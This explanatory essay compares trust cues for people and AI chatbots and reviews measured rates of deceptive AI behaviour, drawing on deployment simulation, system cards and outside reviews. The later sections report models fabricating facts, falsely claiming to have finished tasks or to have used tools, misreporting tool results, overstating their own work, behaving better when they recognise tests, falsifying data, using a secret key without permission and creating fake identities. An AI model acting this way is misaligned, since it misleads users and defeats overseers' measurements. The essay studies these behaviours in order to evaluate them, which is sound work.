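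Developers also change models without renaming them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that a major provider withdrew an update to a chatbot's personality over concerns that it had become more sycophantic. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which kept its name throughout. A user with months of good experience would have had little reason to expect a change, like the crew of the Royal Majesty, whose navigation system had switched to a less accurate method.

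Karny and colleagues point out that a model can drift towards harmful behaviour within one conversation while its tone stays the same, so users get no signal of the change. They built a display that shows activity inside the model linked to six traits, including sycophancy and toxicity. In an experiment with 246 people, those who saw the display were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour. A version that updated with every message worked modestly better than one that did not.

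This kind of cue has no counterpart in people, since a car buyer can't inspect the activity in a salesman's brain. It comes from inside the model, so a smooth manner does not hide it. But the researchers tested it on one small model whose inner workings anyone can inspect. Users of most commercial chatbots would need the developer to provide the display and have to trust the developer's measurements.

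Researchers can test AI systems far more thoroughly than people. If an adviser gets 95 of 100 questions right, his true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Few people would answer 10,000 questions to narrow this range, but a model can do it in an afternoon. If it gets 95% of them right, its accuracy on questions of that kind is almost certainly between 94% and 96%. A model's track record can therefore be better evidence than any person's, provided its version and instructions stay fixed. But the record doesn't measure loyalty, and a chatbot has no reputation of its own to protect, although its maker does.

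### Copies as witnesses

An answer that three people give independently is much more likely to be right than an answer from one person. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers. If all three agree, the chance that they are right is over 98%.

Three copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same training and the same gaps in it. When one gets a question wrong, the others often will too. If each copy is right 80% of the time and they always make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on still has an 80% chance of being right.

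Models from different companies are only partly independent, because they have learned from much of the same text. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, and on one question in ten all three make the same error. If their other mistakes are independent, their agreement raises the chance that they are right to only about 86%. This is one reason to check an important answer against something other than a second chatbot.

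People can also share mistakes, as when colleagues have all heard the same rumour. A person can often find out where each colleague heard it, but ordinary users have no comparable way to trace what two models learned from the same page. A single fault is also more serious in a popular chatbot than in a doctor who is wrong about a drug, because the chatbot's many copies can give the same bad advice to millions of people, while the doctor harms only his own patients.

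### Why some human cues may carry over

Language models learn from text written by people, who tend to write "I think" and "probably" when they are less sure. A model could therefore learn to use such words where an informed writer would. Its hedges would then be evidence of real uncertainty, and readers could interpret them without special training.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judging doubt from wording therefore works for a model's answers if the wording reflects the model's internal probability.

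The participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because most of them knew too little to find a better answer than the model's. This limits the benefit in a test where they must answer at once. Outside such a test, someone who learns that an answer is doubtful can ask a doctor or look it up.

Current evidence suggests that the confidence a model expresses does not reliably match what it knows by default. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined activity inside models and found one pattern that predicts quite accurately whether an answer will be right, and another, nearly unrelated, that governs the confidence the model expresses. The researchers adjusted the second pattern and brought the stated confidence closer to the model's true accuracy. Since models already contain information about whether their answers are likely to be right, developers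 can probably make a chatbot's hedges much more useful. Users can't tell whether developers have done this for a particular model until someone has tested it.

Track records and checkable sources carry over better to AI systems because they don't depend on how a mind works. For example, a train time is right or wrong whether a person or an AI system gives it.

The table compares the cues. Its entries are rough judgements because few researchers have measured the same cue in both people and AI systems. Better training could change some of the entries for AI.

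| Cue | Worth in people | Worth in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Some, though liars can fake it | Little, unless tests show that it matches the system's accuracy |
| Quick answer | Some, because doubt slows people down | Very little |
| Length and detail | A little | Almost none, and it makes readers overconfident |
| Warmth | Weak in a stranger, better if it lasts and costs something | None as a sign of accuracy, and training for warmth can increase errors |
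| Agreement with the user | Good if the person would otherwise object | Weak if the system flatters, though its disagreement is informative |
| Explanation | Fair, because bluffing is hard | Weak unless the user checks the steps |
| Named source | Good once checked | Good once checked, weak before |
| Contradictions | Good sign of an error or a lie | Good sign of an error, though consistent answers can also be wrong |
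| General disclaimer | Almost none | Cannot identify wrong answers, but may reduce excessive trust |
| Track record | Good for similar tasks and similar stakes | Very good for the same task, version and instructions, otherwise weak |
| Several advisers agreeing | Strong if they are independent | Weak for copies, somewhat better for different models |

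## Measured rates of false and misleading behaviour in AI systems

One user sees too few of a chatbot's answers to judge how often it misleads people, but developers can examine hundreds of thousands of conversations. Their results can look like a base rate for misleading replies, but only some come close to one.

### Errors, inventions and contradictions

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when her library closes on Sunday. It answers "five o'clock", but the library is shut all day. The chatbot may have repeated an old timetable it found online, which is an honest error. It may have found nothing and made up a plausible time, which is often called a hallucination. Or its search may have failed, and it may have told her that it had checked the library's website. That statement contradicts information the model had, because its written reasoning mentioned the failure.

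She sees the same wrong answer each time, but what she should trust next depends on the cause. An old timetable is a reason to look for a newer one. A chatbot that invents a closing time may also invent a phone number. If it falsely claims to have checked, its reports about its own work are poor evidence too.

Anthropic makes similar distinctions in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, honesty includes asserting only what the model believes to be true and not guessing when its confidence is low. An honest error can meet both standards. Inventing a closing time breaks the standard against guessing, and falsely claiming to have checked breaks the standard of asserting only what the model believes.

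### How graders tell them apart, and how often they err

Most graders are AI models. A grader can find factual errors by checking a reply's claims against the web. If a chatbot says a library is open on Sundays, a search may show that the library is shut, but not why the chatbot got it wrong. A grader finds contradictions by comparing the model's written reasoning with its reply. It is harder to tell honest errors from inventions, because a model that answers from its training alone leaves no source to inspect.

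The names of the categories can be misleading. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, defines "fabricated facts" as information a model presents as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a model invented a shop's closing time but its reasoning showed no doubt about it, the error would not count. A model could therefore invent many facts and still have a low rate of "fabricated facts".

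Williams and colleagues say their validated graders may still be imperfect, but they give no error rates. Other OpenAI documents give some indication of how such graders err. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI staff reviewed cases in which two automated judges disagreed. One judge had flagged behaviour as suspicious that the other did not count as a failure, and had missed some cases in which the model misbehaved and then admitted it. OpenAI decided to drop the two affected tests until it had improved them.

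When a fault is rare, even a small rate of grading errors can make it look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies contain a certain fault, and a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.2% of the sound replies. It flags 90 faulty replies and about 200 sound ones, so the measured rate is nearly three times the true one.

### Why scores on hard tests are not base rates

Developers often test models on difficult conversations because easy ones produce too few failures to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one set of tests on cases that earlier models handled badly, and a test of factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors. OpenAI warns that the error rates in both do not represent those in ordinary use.

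The table uses figures from Williams and colleagues to show how much GPT-5.4's failure rate on hard prompts can differ from its rate in real conversations. It covers forbidden content because OpenAI has no comparable hard-prompt scores for deception.

| Type of forbidden reply | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
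| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and over 1,200 times for graphic violence, so no single correction would convert one rate into the other. A score of zero on the hard prompts did not mean the behaviour was absent from real use.

Results on hard prompts are also an unreliable guide to whether a problem is growing. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, these results predicted the direction of the change only seven times.

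Readers can easily mistake a test score for a base rate. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't mean that one in 24 of Astra's answers is false. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives the figures as scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and doesn't explain what they are percentages of. It also describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The ratio between the two scores is almost the same, so the benchmark may be that test, in which case the scores don't measure errors about the rest of the world.

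### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use before anyone uses it. It calls the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to an existing model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
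3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Graders label the replies for each behaviour on a fixed list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose the sample includes the woman's question about the library. The new model is given her actual question and everything she and the old model wrote before it. If it claims to have checked a website it could not open, the grader labels the reply as a false claim about tools, even if nobody predicted that library hours might cause trouble.

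Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 concerned harmful or forbidden content and most of the rest were forms of deception. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The rates could differ in the excluded conversations.

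### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how often a fault would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The table shows the results for seven kinds of deceptive behaviour, as rates per 100,000 replies.

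| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
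| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The simulation's best forecast was for false claims about tools, which tripled as predicted. Its worst was for the browser trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The trick was 21 times as common as predicted. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

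Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The second result is of limited use, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. The method is more promising as a warning of large changes than as a precise measurement. It predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for hard prompts.

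Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This explanation is plausible, and engineers can test it by improving the simulation.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but then improved the simulation and replaced them. They settled the new forecasts after the release but before looking at the real results. They also corrected an error that had made their method look better: they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. This openness about mistakes is valuable because outsiders can't check the underlying conversations.

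GPT-5.4's seven real rates add up to 1,113 per 100,000, which gives a rough figure for deception overall. Some replies may have had more than one fault, so if the graders were right, the share with at least one is between 0.3% and 1.1%.

### A version that uses public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The simulation with WildChat data correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

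The public version is least accurate for the behaviours that matter most for trust. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) singles out six behaviours most closely connected with using tools and carrying out longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. All six are in the table of deceptive behaviours, including fabricated facts and false claims about tools. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. However, the paper also gives an average error of only 3.6 times for all the misaligned behaviours it tracked, so the two averages must have been calculated differently, and the 37 should not be taken too literally.

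Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning contained doubts.

### Recent rates and what they are rates of

A model can have a low error rate per claim and a much higher one per reply. AIgazine reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 on prompts meant to resemble real conversations, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of replies contained at least one major error. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a reply with seven or eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing a mistake.

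For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour is serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged milder faults, such as overstated confidence or success, in 13.62% of tasks. Not all of these faults involve misleading anyone. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of its customers.

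The count of 34 is also sensitive to false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged one task in 2,000 would produce about 27 false alarms. OpenAI describes four of the flagged cases, and they look like real misbehaviour. In one, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking the user. But the monitor also has a higher level, for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and outside artificial tests every flag at that level has been a false alarm.

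Anthropic measured how often its models gave dishonest summaries of their own coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The high rate for Sonnet 4.6 suggests the test concentrated on situations that encourage overstatement, so the 4.6% is better evidence of improvement than of how often Fable 5 misleads programmers.

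| Model | What was counted | Rate | Out of all | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Incorrect claims | 0.8% | Claims | Prompts resembling real use |
| GPT-5.2 | Replies with a major error | 5.8% | Replies | Prompts resembling real use |
| GPT-5.4 | "Fabricated facts" | 0.32% | Replies | Real conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Serious misbehaviour | 0.063% | Tasks | Simulated staff coding |
| GPT-6 Astra | Milder faults | 13.62% | Tasks | Simulated staff coding |
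| Claude Fable 5 | Dishonest summaries | 4.6% | Summaries of coding work | Developer's test |

It would be a mistake to rank the models by this table, since almost every row counts something different.

An independent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, gives several models the same questions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall but only 15th for its "non-hallucination rate", which is based on how often a model answers incorrectly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance.

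A model that answers the most questions correctly can still often give a wrong answer, rather than respond "I don't know", when it doesn't have the right one. Suppose two models each get 240 of 1,000 questions wrong. The first answers 600 correctly and responds "I don't know" to 160, while the second answers 400 correctly and responds "I don't know" to 360. When the first model doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. For someone who wants to know how often an answer is wrong, the relevant figure is the share of each model's answers that were wrong, which was 29% for the first and 37.5% for the second.

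### What a rate means for one user

The chance of meeting a fault at least once in n replies, if it occurs in a share p of them, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A person who reads 20 replies a day reads 7,300 a year. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, she has a 52% chance of reading at least one reply with that fault in a year.

| Faults per 100,000 replies | Chance of meeting one within a year | Average number in a year |
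|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.7 |
| 35 (GPT-5.4's calculator hacking) | 92% | 2.6 |
| 322 (GPT-5.4's fabricated facts) | Nearly 100% | 24 |

She might not notice any of them. The calculation also assumes that every reply carries the same risk, which is unlikely. A model can misstate a tool's results only if the conversation involves tools. If one reply in ten does, GPT-5.4's rate of 207 per 100,000 becomes about 2% of those replies. As with fraud, the right reference class depends on what she is doing, and an average over all conversations could be badly wrong for someone who mainly asks for research with sources.

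### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misleads people in 1% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.1% of tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves as usual in the rest, the measured rate will be 0.19%, about a fifth of the rate in ordinary conversations.

AI models can often recognise tests easily. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it correctly identified 99% to 100% of those from ordinary tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so it seems to see simulated conversations much like real ones. Unprompted, the model mentioned being in a test of its alignment far less often. It did so in its reasoning in 27% of one set of tests designed to reveal scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations.

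GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Recognising tests therefore probably doesn't explain Astra's improvement, unless Astra often recognised them without saying so in its reasoning.

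Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a much higher rate. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much the model reasoned. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Apollo had only three days for its tests and considers low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions weak evidence either way.

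### Developers as their own examiners

OpenAI chooses which behaviours to count, defines them and uses its own models as graders. This can bias the results even if its staff are honest. A grader from the same family as the model it grades might share that model's mistakes, as copies of a model do.

Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models by four developers, and they warn that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. A different judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so that check can't rule out favouritism. The ranking of 11 of the models also closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, which is a better check.

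Outside examiners can see weaknesses that a developer has reason to overlook. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for one of these reviews (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on unpublished material, examined the claim that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. It concluded that the risk report did not adequately support that claim.

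METR's criticism is of the evidence, and the risk could still be very low. METR also did not measure how often Claude misleads ordinary users. But its verdict is a good reason not to accept a developer's conclusion just because a long report accompanies it. Anthropic has since raised its rating of a related risk, catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests.

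Results from outside tests can also depend heavily on the test's instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the task and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Such behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Because one change in the instructions made this much difference, neither figure is the model's general rate of misconduct.

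### Rare faults and new versions

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in 10 million replies, a simulation of a million replies has about a 10% chance of containing an example. Yet a chatbot that gave a billion replies a day would produce that fault about 100 times daily. Deliberately hard tests are better for finding such faults, but they can't show how common the faults are.

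An audit that finds nothing new can still miss rare problems. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculate that this rules out only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

Rates also go out of date. The rate of false claims about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a user who relied on the older figure would have trusted GPT-5.4 far too much. For many behaviours, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, possibly because users were asking different things or OpenAI had changed the model's instructions.

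OpenAI changed its simulation so much after releasing GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for that model with the real rates. It says it will prioritise such comparisons in future. Until it does, GPT-5.4 remains the main test of whether its forecasts can be trusted.
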